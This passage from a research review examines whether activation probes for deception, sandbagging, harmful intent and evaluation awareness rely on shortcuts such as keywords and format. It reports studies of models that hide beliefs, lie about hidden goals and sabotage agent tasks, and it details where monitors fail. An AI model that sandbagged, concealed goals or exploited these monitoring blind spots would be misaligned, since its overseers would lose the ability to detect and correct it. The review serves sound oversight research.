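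The commitment result is the best evidence here that a probe for deception can use more than vocabulary. The last result is harder to interpret because the paper compares the probes with what can be recovered from the prompt. If the model writes down its decision while reasoning, a probe on later activations could pick up the decision from that text, and so could a text classifier that saw the reasoning.

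Testing on new data makes the comparison more demanding. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained a probe and a TF-IDF classifier, which is based on word counts, on synthetic conversations and tested them on other datasets. The TF-IDF classifier did significantly worse. This is the expected result if the probe had learned something more general than the vocabulary of its training set.

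A text-only classifier can sometimes work without word counts. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) used six features of an answer, covering negation, hedging, length and word variety. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, these features separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.715, even without the question. On HaluEval QA they reached 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A truth probe trained on HaluEval QA could therefore do very well by measuring length.

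Namjoo and colleagues also reduced the problem by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that most reinforced the surface differences and refitting the classifier, then restoring any pairs they could. TruthfulQA shrank from 790 pairs to 476, and the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.528. But this method removes only differences that the six features measure. It may also remove some legitimate evidence, since the right answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

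### Harmless text that still looks harmful

The best-known case against safety probes concerns malicious prompts, not deception. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell harmful requests from ordinary ones, using the last layer's activation at the last token. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers that counted words and short phrases were between 84% and 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%.

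This much shows only that a shortcut was available. To find out whether the probes used it, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful content and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had it reword the harmless versions. These are the results for prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, with probes that had learned "harmless" from Alpaca:

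| Model | Accuracy on original data | Harmless versions flagged | Reworded harmless versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Across all the datasets, accuracy on the harmless versions fell by 63 to 91 points, to between 8% and 37%, meaning the probes flagged most of these prompts as malicious. A probe that responded only to words like "bomb" would have changed its answer once the word was gone, so the phrasing must have had a large effect. Wang and colleagues call such phrasing "instructional patterns".

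The other cue they identify is trigger words. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

The rewriting has a weakness because GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sound or look like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the probes' flags may therefore be reactions to odd text, which was rare in the harmless training data. Rewording would change both the oddness and the phrasing, so it can't show which one the probes react to. A better check would be to make equally strange substitutions in ordinary harmless prompts and see whether the probes flag those too.

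Wang and colleagues also argue that the language models understand harmfulness even though the probes don't use that understanding. When asked directly, the models classified at least 96.5% of prompts correctly. But these were the original prompts, with their cues intact, so the models could have used the same shortcuts as the probes.

Other work suggests that probes can do better on the same task. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so final punctuation alone nearly separates them. Llorente-Saguer removed it, then fitted directions on 100 prompts from each set. Across 12 small models, these directions averaged an AUROC of 0.982 on test data that included two other sets of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

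This seems to conflict with another result in *False Sense of Security*, where a probe trained on one set of harmful questions caught none of the harmful prompts in a different benchmark. But that detection rate depends on a fixed threshold, so a general drop in scores could reduce it to zero without lowering the AUROC. The two studies also used different training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, Llorente-Saguer's directions caught about 80% of harmful prompts, which is much less impressive than their AUROC of 0.982.

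### When removing words reverses the ranking

*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) also studies probes for malicious prompts rather than deception. When it removed the words that best predicted the label, AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several language models. The paper concludes that the probes work as sophisticated keyword counters.

The fall shows that the words mattered. But an AUROC below 0.10 means the probe's ranking is reversed, so the probe still detects a difference between the edited texts.

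For example, suppose malicious prompts score 4 and harmless ones −1, and the cue words contribute 6 points to each malicious score. Without those words, the malicious prompts score −2, below the harmless ones, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0. The remaining difference might come from a feature that the cue words had outweighed, or from the deletion itself, if malicious prompts lost many words and became broken fragments while harmless prompts lost few.

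The result is not evidence that activations contain nothing about intent beyond keywords. It does show why researchers should report the direction of a ranking. Some papers, including Llorente-Saguer's for its unsupervised methods, report the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC, so 0.10 would appear as a reassuring 0.90.

*The Illusion of Intent* tests probes on pairs of malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary, so no cue words need to be deleted. Standard probes had trouble with these pairs. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs made probes substantially more robust.

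### Removing written evidence of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias

Boxo and colleagues studied behaviours closer to deception in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The system prompt or the model's written reasoning can reveal these behaviours, for example by telling the model to underperform. When the researchers filtered out such text, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. People who evaluate text-based monitors routinely filter in this way, because sandbagging is easy to detect when the monitor's input includes the instruction to sandbag.

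They also trained model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a particular fault in order to study it. These models showed the behaviour without ever mentioning it:

| Behaviour | AUROC with the written evidence present | AUROC on model organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |

The sandbagging result is close to 0.5, so that probe seems to have no usable signal, whereas *The Illusion of Intent* reported a reversal. The comparison is imperfect because training a model organism changes the model as well as removing the written evidence. A probe fitted to the organism might find a signal in another direction. Still, the result is a serious concern for detecting models that don't write out their plans.

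If a model writes "I'll get this one wrong on purpose", that sentence is excellent evidence of sandbagging, and a probe that uses it is not taking a shortcut in the usual sense. But a text monitor could use the same sentence, so the probe adds little.

A researcher can remove the evidence by deleting the sentence and rerunning the model, or by keeping the text and excluding that sentence's activations from the probe's average. Deleting the sentence may change how the model represents everything after it. Excluding its activations avoids this, but later activations still contain traces of it, so a probe can pass this test while depending on the sentence.

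### Format as the cue

A probe can use a text's format as a shortcut, just as it can use keywords. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. These probes are usually trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so a probe could be detecting only the format.

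Devbunova crossed format with context. She matched the lengths of the two original sets and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. For conversational test prompts she used opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue dataset. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation:

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
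|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test prompts | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions tracked the format almost perfectly. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than formality. Some rewrites accidentally included an answer, which partly hid the shortcut. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites.

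The second probe may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from instead of whether they were tests. All the rewritten requests came from DeepSeek-V3, and all the conversational tests came from one dataset. Both probes also labelled all 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as deployment, although these are test sets too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second probe's result as recovering a genuine signal of context, but the evidence for that probe is much weaker than the evidence against the standard one.

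A second study shows that removing a cue can also remove what one wants to measure. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell three types of reasoning apart, using one dataset for each type. The probes were 100% accurate, but their accuracy fell to chance after the researchers subtracted the part of the activations predictable from the data source, the number of options and the response length.

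Since each dataset supplied only one type of reasoning, subtracting each dataset's mean activation makes the average activation identical for all three types. A linear probe would perform at chance whether or not the model represented reasoning types. The experiment shows that the original accuracy was not good evidence that the model represents them, but it can't show that format was the only difference between the datasets.

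### Probes that fire on a single technical word

Even a well-trained monitor can depend too much on individual words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) examines probes that detect requests about chemical and biological weapons. The probes raised false alarms on technical terms even though earlier training sets included plenty of harmless scientific text. The researchers attribute this to pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result.

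To measure the problem, they chose about 64 alarming biological terms and placed them in innocent settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Another model rated how suspicious each prompt was, and they kept the 448 rated clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this set than on the usual test data. So did a fine-tuned language model used as a classifier, so the weakness isn't specific to linear probes.

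Their remedy averages the probe's scores over short windows of text and raises an alarm only when several windows have high averages. This helped, but long expert conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

The same paper has some of the better evidence that probes don't just match strings of characters. The researchers encoded prompts with simple ciphers, such as replacing each letter with a number, so no alarming word appeared in the text. An existing probe was near chance on these prompts, with an AUROC of about 0.60. After the language model was fine-tuned to read the ciphers, the same probe reached up to 0.9885 without retraining. This rules out dependence on spelling but not on vocabulary, because the probe might still have been responding to the model's representation of a decoded keyword.

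### How to make a deletion test fair

The main objection to deletion tests is that a lower score can have several causes. The probe may have relied on a shortcut, the deleted words may have been real evidence, or the damaged text may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. Elazar and colleagues reject simple deletion because of this mismatch with the training data. They instead replace part of the input with the matching part of another example, which keeps each part fluent.

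If a researcher deletes cue words, the most useful control is to delete the same number of random words from the same texts. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.95 on the original text and 0.60 without the cue words. If random deletion gives 0.93, most of the drop comes from losing the cue words. If it gives 0.62, nearly all of the drop comes from general damage to the text. The random words should be about as rare as the cue words and of the same kind, since losing "the" does less damage than losing a noun. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same idea to activations, comparing the effect of removing a probe's direction with that of removing 500 random directions along which the activations vary about as much.

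The researcher should also delete the same number of words from each class, so that gaps in the text don't become a new cue, and then retrain the probe on the edited text. If the original probe scores 0.55 on the edited text and the retrained one scores 0.94, the text still contained enough information to separate the classes, and the original probe had relied on the deleted words. If both score 0.55, the deletion may have removed the only evidence.

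Cue words are worth deleting one at a time as well as together. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed language models playing Werewolf, a game in which secret "wolves" pose as ordinary villagers. Wolves scored 0.139 higher than villagers, after adjustment, on a dictionary measure of emotional intensity. Removing the single Chinese word *tai* ("too") reduced the difference to 0.002, while removing any other word barely changed it. Players used *tai* in phrases like "too much of a coincidence", which aren't especially emotional.

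For deception, researchers can often change what makes a reply false instead of deleting cue words. If the prompt reads "You deleted the log and Ben copied it", the reply "I did not delete the log" is a lie. If the prompt reads "Ben deleted the log and you copied it", the same reply is true. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that counts single words must score 0.5. Swapping "delete" and "copy" throughout half of the examples has the same effect on a classifier that counts word pairs such as "you deleted". A probe that still separates the lies from the true replies can't be counting words, though it may only be detecting that the reply contradicts the prompt.

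## Testing the probe on other kinds of deception

Deleting cue words only tests for cues that a researcher has thought of. Testing the probe on a new dataset can expose the others too, because a cue that marks lies in one dataset often doesn't mark them in another.

The full version of this test is a transfer matrix, in which a researcher trains a probe on each dataset and tests every probe on all of them. Three datasets give nine scores. Three of these come from testing each probe on held-out examples from its own dataset, and the other six come from testing it on the other datasets.

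Running all six is worthwhile because transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Luikham trained probes to sort a model's replies into fabrications, omissions and honest answers. The probe trained on uninstructed deception recognised all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. The probe trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of the uninstructed fabrications and 39% of the uninstructed omissions.

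### A replication on five small models

A replication in August 2026 built such a matrix from three datasets that the safety organisation Apollo Research released with the study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The datasets cover role-play, the insider-trading scenario, and multiple-choice questions on which the model may be sandbagging. The replication used five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For each model, it averaged the activations over each reply at a layer just over a quarter of the way up and fitted a logistic regression to these averages.

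On held-out examples from the same dataset, AUROC averaged between 0.88 and 0.91. The 30 transfers, six for each model, averaged 0.468, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Only 11 of the 30 scores were below 0.5, but some were far below. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging scored between 0.157 and 0.273, so in all five models they usually ranked honest answers above deceptive ones. The other 25 scores average about 0.52. It is better to report the score for every transfer, because an average can obscure a consistent reversal.

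The result is limited partly because Llama-3.3-70B wrote all the replies and the small models only read them. If the larger model gives a wrong answer on purpose, a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to identify it as wrong, so its activations may contain no sign of a lie. Yet probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 to 1.00 even on the smallest model, so they were probably detecting something easier than a deliberate mistake, perhaps something in the prompt. Small models may also be poor subjects in general. Across 31 open models, Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors worked better on more capable ones.

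The replication also doesn't contradict Apollo's original AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Those came from a much larger model and probes trained on instruction pairs, and the replication reproduced the published values from Apollo's own scores. But Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the alarm threshold. Correcting it lowered the share of deceptive replies the probe caught at a 1% false positive rate from at least 96% to 73%.

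The choice of layer and other settings may also matter. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) also trained a probe on Apollo's role-play data and tested it on sandbagging, using one of the same five models, Llama-3.1-8B. It reported 0.606 at layer 15, whereas the replication got 0.157 at about layer 9. Layer 15 had transferred best in earlier work, so the 0.606 may be a little high. Still, a reversal that disappears at another layer is weak evidence that role-play and sandbagging have opposite representations throughout the model.

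### Why a transfer might fail

A shortcut is only one possible reason for a failed transfer. The table lists four possible reasons and the results we would expect from each.

| Explanation | What one would expect |
|---|---|
| The probe learned a shortcut | Transfer improves once the training data break the link between the cue and the label |
| Deception comes in several kinds, each with its own direction | Transfer between kinds stays poor even when wording and format match |
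| Another model wrote the training text | Transfer improves when the monitored model writes its own training replies |
| The test replies are not really lies | The model behaves elsewhere as if it believed what it said |

A shortcut can produce both chance-level scores and reversals. Suppose a probe detects only whether a reply has some cue, such as theatrical prose. If a share p of the lies and a share q of the honest replies have the cue, then

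AUROC = ½ + (p − q)/2

If 90% of the lies and 10% of the honest replies in the training data are theatrical, the probe scores 0.90 there. It scores 0.50 on a dataset where the shares are 50% and 50%, and 0.30 where they are 30% and 70%, even though it does the same thing each time. A change of format, such as from role-play dialogues to multiple-choice answers, could easily alter these shares.

The probes that Natarajan and colleagues matched to particular kinds of deception give some support to the idea that deception comes in several kinds. Luikham's results suggest that the kinds partly overlap. The directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication had a cosine of 0.52, and for omission it was 0.44. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and two random directions would give about 0.01. But the prompts in both sets had the same format, which may account for some of the overlap.

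In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found many separate directions for deception in a single model. They had language models argue for right or wrong answers to exam questions and trained a probe to tell the two kinds of argument apart. They then removed the probe's direction from every activation, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. They counted about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones.

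This doesn't mean that there are 100 kinds of deception, because a single difference between lies and honest replies can produce more than one "deception direction". Suppose activations have two coordinates, and lies average +1 on both while honest replies average −1. The noise is independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 on the first coordinate and 4 on the second. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (1, 0.25), because the second coordinate is noisier, and it is right 87% of the time. Removing that direction leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a new probe finds a second direction and is right 65% of the time.

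*Caught in the Act* also used only one type of data, so its experiment could not have separated one kind of deception from another. Boxo and colleagues meant the removal procedure partly as a check that their probes were not just using correlated features. But a persuasive tone that accompanied the wrong answers could also remain detectable after many rounds of removal.

### Training on text that another model wrote

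Researchers call training text off-policy if the model under study didn't write it. A model that reads someone else's lie isn't lying, so its activations might represent a false statement or a dishonest speaker without representing any intention of its own to deceive. A probe trained on those activations might then miss the model's own lies.

Off-policy text can also create a shortcut. If another model wrote the lies in a dataset and the monitored model wrote the honest replies, a probe could separate them by how much probability the monitored model assigns to the words.

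Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), and deception showed the largest drop in AUROC when the test data came from a new domain. This result is about a change of domain, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from who wrote the text.

Off-policy text also can't fully explain the August replication. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the replies in all three datasets, so the text was off-policy both when the probes succeeded and when they failed. Off-policy text might still have contributed if the small models had no state of lying for the probes to detect, leaving only dataset-specific cues.

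### When the test replies may not be lies

A model trained to say something false may have come to believe it, or may have learned to give the answer automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed something different from what they said. A probe that doesn't flag these models may therefore be correct.

They therefore trained 13 new models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. Models in one set secretly assume that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, and deny it when asked. To test whether these models held the belief, the researchers gave them tasks where the user's gender matters indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, which requires a masculine or feminine ending. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the intended gender in 78% of cases.

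The detectors still did much worse than on lies the model had been prompted to tell. The instruction-pair probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and honest replies it classified correctly, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. The probe could still rank the replies to some extent, but its threshold no longer worked. Reporting transfer results at a fixed threshold as well as by AUROC is therefore useful.

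The researchers also gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender through a system prompt, without any extra training. The instruction-pair probe was again near chance, so the training can't be the only cause of its failure. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this model but did worse on the trained models, so the training seems to have caused that drop.

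### Checking for patterns of phrasing

Negation is one phrasing pattern that can reverse a truth probe. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but one affirms and the other denies. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, use a formula from earlier work that separates the two properties:

activation = average + τ·g + τ·p·d

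Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction g represents truth in general, and d represents the part that changes sign under negation.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction g + d. If g and d are at right angles, moving from the average to a true statement changes the probe's score by |g|² + |d|² for an affirmative statement and by |g|² − |d|² for a negated one. With lengths of 1 for g and 1.5 for d, the changes are 3.25 and −1.25, so the probe gets negated statements backwards. A probe that uses only g avoids this problem.

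Long and colleagues trained both types of probe on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 new datasets, which included sentences joined by "and" or "or". The probes predicted whether the model would answer "True" or "False", sometimes after it was told to answer incorrectly. Both types did well on Llama-3.1-8B, but only the type that allowed for negation was stable across layers on Gemma-2-9B.

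Moustafa and colleagues used a similar probe, called Truth2D, to test whether deception probes were merely learning phrasing. They trained on lies from several sources, including conversations with fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested on four kinds of deception from a benchmark called Liars' Bench. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at two-thirds of the model's depth:

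| Test | Logistic probe | Truth2D | Probe trained on the test's own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Truth2D barely changed the results, so the failures probably don't come from a simple confusion between lying and negation. Other patterns of phrasing could still be responsible. The last column shows that the activations contained enough information to separate the classes, but the probes in that column used activations from a follow-up question after the reply and could also have relied on shortcuts.

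Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the 0.13 appears because the model represents an ordinary fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe scores denials as more honest than other replies, which could reverse its scores on this test without a reversed representation of deception. In Al Zami and colleagues' test of this type, calling every denial a lie was enough for an AUROC of 0.916, so scoring every denial as more honest than other replies would give 0.084. A probe could easily learn to do this if its training lies were mostly confident inventions.

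Training on a mixture of lie types did not help either. At two-thirds depth, the full mixture did not give the best result on any test in the table. Adding only fabrications to the training data worked best for the first test, adding nothing worked best for the second, and adding only omissions worked best for the last two.

### Choosing which parts of the activations to use

If a probe fails on new data because it relies on the wrong features, its training data may still contain the right ones. Yoo and Skapars looked for them using principal components. The first component is the direction along which the training activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. They kept the first 100 components of the role-play data and trained probes on subsets of them.

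To find out how well any subset of components could do, they used a greedy search, which starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still come from the role-play data, so the new dataset only influences which components the probe can use. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average.

These components were hard to identify without labels from the new dataset. Choosing the ones with the most variance worked only on the easiest of three test sets. Choosing the ones the original probe weighted most heavily did about as well as using all of them, so the probe relied mainly on components that didn't transfer.

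Yoo and Skapars then had a language model choose. For each component, it saw the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. It described the difference and rated from 1 to 10 how likely that difference was to matter in other settings. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both of two runs. The probe trained on those 19 never used the test data:

| Test set | All features | 19 chosen from descriptions | Greedy search | Share of the gap closed |
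|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report to a manager | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The share of the gap closed is the improvement from the 19 components divided by the improvement from the greedy search. For insider trading, it is (0.881 − 0.706)/(0.929 − 0.706), or 78%. On the third test set, where the model has to confirm or deny what it did, the original probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room for improvement.

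This result supports the shortcut explanation for the insider-trading test. The role-play data contained a direction that worked on that test, but the ordinary probe put too much weight on other features. If the two datasets involved entirely separate kinds of deception, leaving out components should not have helped so much.

The case is weaker for sandbagging. The greedy search reached 0.832, but it chose components because they worked on that dataset, so it may have picked ones that detect an incidental cue in the data. Cross-validation protects against overfitting to particular examples, but not against a cue that runs through the whole dataset. The experiments also cover only one model and one training dataset, and nobody has checked that the chosen components do what their descriptions suggest.

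### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The best evidence that a probe can transfer widely comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues. Their dataset, FIBS, combines 28 families of conversations. About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". The original reply and the answer to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive, so a deceptive first reply doesn't reveal whether the final answer is a lie. The researchers also balanced the labels and controlled for length and the number of messages. Where a family included lies that a model had written itself, they added off-policy examples so that the probe could not use the source of the text as a shortcut.

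They trained four types of probe on each model's activations. The simplest type averages linear probes from six layers. EFC, one of the more complex types, combines the six layers and uses both the average activation and how activations vary together across tokens.

At test time, the researchers usually add a follow-up question and insert both possible answers in turn. For a model that may have done something the user didn't ask for, the score is

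contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

If the style of the conversation raises both scores by 3, the difference between them stays the same. Using the difference therefore removes the effect of any cue that affects both scores equally, but not of one that affects them differently.

The main tests use AI agents that carry out a harmless task for a user. In some runs, the system prompt also gives the agent a hidden side task, such as leaking passwords or downloading malware. A language model labels the agent's steps, and the probe has to identify the steps from the first act of sabotage onward. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor, which reads the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, where agents do system administration, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

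The differences were larger at a false positive rate of 1%. This table compares EFC with Claude Haiku 5.5 on the same BashArena steps:

| Agent | AUROC, Haiku 5.5 | AUROC, EFC | Sabotage steps caught, Haiku 5.5 | Sabotage steps caught, EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

The probes didn't always catch the most sabotage. When Kimi K3 was the agent on SHADE-Arena, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1% of the sabotage steps and EFC caught 64.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to score about half of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, so we don't know how well Opus would have done without its provider's safety filter. The researchers also set every detector's threshold using the honest steps in the test data, but a developer would have to choose a threshold in advance.

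The probes seem to have detected more than the instruction to pursue a side task. A probe that detected only the instruction would score an agent's steps before the sabotage as high as those after it, even though the earlier steps count as honest. Based on the step counts, its AUROC on SHADE-Arena would be between 0.81 and 0.85 for the three largest agents, well below the observed 0.987. The probes also seemed to work even when the agent rarely mentioned its side task. Qwen3.5-397B used phrases like "side task" or "penetration test" in 125 to 423 of the 628 BashArena runs for each side task, and Kimi K3 in only 8 to 24, yet EFC did best on Kimi K3.

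Almost none of the training text came from the models under test, so these results also count against off-policy text as a general explanation for failed transfer. Training on more examples helped, but with the number of examples fixed, using more of the 28 families made little difference. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a loss.

### Lies that the text does not reveal

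A text monitor can catch most of the sabotage in those tests, so a probe could do well on them without detecting what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore tested eight more models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals. The most complex type of probe, a small transformer, had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately fails mathematics questions.

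The lies and the honest denials concern different topics, so a probe might respond to any topic that featured heavily in the model's extra training. The eighth model can be used to check for this. It secretly promotes a fictional company, Bird Labs, but only when one line of the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. It has no such goal for users of the free service, so the same denial is true.

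At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the lies to business customers and flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, so it must depend on more than the topic. But the topic may still have had some effect, because the probe separated the denials to free users from the model's other honest denials with an AUROC of 0.75.

A simpler method did about as well as the probe on the eight models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". The median AUROC was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe. Both results indicate that the models had information about whether their answers were truthful.

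### Why a successful transfer can mislead

Transfer also succeeds when both datasets contain the same cue. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer of a small model. The lies on both subjects used the same template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise it. Changing only the subject can show whether a probe depends on the subject, but not whether it depends on the template.

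Hiding the system prompt removes one common cue. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on instructed deception and tests them on three sets from Liars' Bench, using only the user's message and the reply. Whether a reply counts as a lie depends on what the model said in separate, neutral conversations, so the transcript alone doesn't determine the label. The label could still correlate with something visible in the transcript, such as the difficulty of the question.

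Before running the transfer, a researcher can measure how often each known cue occurs in the test set's lies and in its honest replies. If 80% of the lies and 20% of the honest replies have the cue, a probe that detects only the cue will score 0.80, so that score would be weak evidence that a probe detects deception. If 30% of the lies and 70% of the honest replies in another test set have the cue, the same probe will score 0.30. A probe that scores 0.80 on this second set must be using something other than the cue.

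## Testing the probe at different time scales

When a probe fails on new data, its transfer scores don't show whether it relied on something that lasts through a whole reply, such as a florid style, or on something brief, such as a giveaway word. A researcher can investigate this by splitting the activations into slow and fast parts along the tokens and testing the probe on each. This is the most direct test of whether a deception probe relies on a frequency artifact, if "frequency" means how quickly activations change from token to token.

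### How a band filter works

The discrete cosine transform gives the strengths of the waves that make up one coordinate's values along a text. A researcher can set some of these strengths to zero before an inverse transform turns them back into values. A low-pass filter removes the fast waves, leaving a smoothed sequence. A high-pass filter removes the slow waves, leaving only each value's difference from its surroundings. A band-pass filter keeps only the waves in a middle range of frequencies.

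For example, four tokens with the values 6, 2, 2, 6 can be written as a constant 4 plus a wave of +2, −2, −2, +2, which is wave number 2 when N is 4. A low-pass filter that keeps only the constant part returns 4, 4, 4, 4, and the matching high-pass filter returns 2, −2, −2, 2. The high-pass values add up to zero, as they do whenever a filter removes the constant part.

The wave with index k repeats every 2N/k tokens, because its angle grows by πk/N at each token and a full cycle is 2π. The period therefore depends on the text's length, N, so index 8 has a period of 128 tokens in a 512-token text but 10 tokens in a 40-token reply. No wave can have a period shorter than two tokens, since the fastest a sequence can alternate is up at one token and down at the next.

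For a linear probe, filtering the activations before scoring them gives the same result as filtering the scores, apart from the constant b. A researcher who has saved only the token scores can therefore still run the test on a probe with fixed weights.

There is no need to run this test on a probe that uses mean pooling. The mean is the zero-frequency term, so removing any other band leaves every reply's score unchanged, and removing the zero-frequency term gives every reply the same score, which lowers AUROC to 0.5. Experiments are still useful for finding out whether the other bands contain evidence of deception that such a probe misses, and which bands matter to probes with other pooling rules.

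### Parts of speech, dialogue acts and topics in BERT

Tamkin and colleagues introduced this kind of filtering for language models. They used BERT, an older model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. They filtered each of the 768 coordinates of its activations along the tokens and trained classifiers to label every token from its filtered activation. One classifier predicted the word's part of speech, another predicted the utterance's dialogue act (such as an apology or a hedge), and a third predicted which of 20 internet discussion groups the document came from.

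They divided the frequencies into five bands. These are the periods for a 512-token text:

| Band | Indices | Period listed in the paper | Period from 2N/k | Task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 256 tokens or more | 1,024 tokens or constant | Topic |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 32–256 | 128–512 | |
| Mid | 9–33 | 8–32 | 31–114 | Dialogue acts |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 2–8 | 8–30 | |
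| High | 130–511 | 1–2 | 2–8 | Part of speech |

The listed periods are about four times too short. This changes what the bands mean but not the accuracies. The paper associates the middle band with single sentences, but waves of 31 to 114 tokens are closer to a few sentences or a short paragraph.

The high band was the best band for parts of speech, though the unfiltered activations did better. The middle band was about as good as the unfiltered activations for dialogue acts. For topics, the low band did much better than the unfiltered activations, and Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fast variation may be harmful for that task. Pooling is a simpler explanation. A classifier that uses unfiltered activations has to predict the topic from a single token, which may be a word like "the". A low-pass filter brings each token's activations close to the document's average, so the classifier can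 use evidence from all the words.

Arithmetic also explains some of the poor scores. Suppose every token in a document has the same label, such as its topic, and a filter removes the constant part of the activations. If the filter covers the same tokens as the classifier, the filtered activations in each document add up to zero, so their average is zero for every topic. In the ridge formula v = c/(s + λ), the covariance c with the label is then zero in every direction, and so is every weight. Logistic regression gives the same result. A linear classifier can then do no better than guessing, even if the fast waves look quite different across topics.

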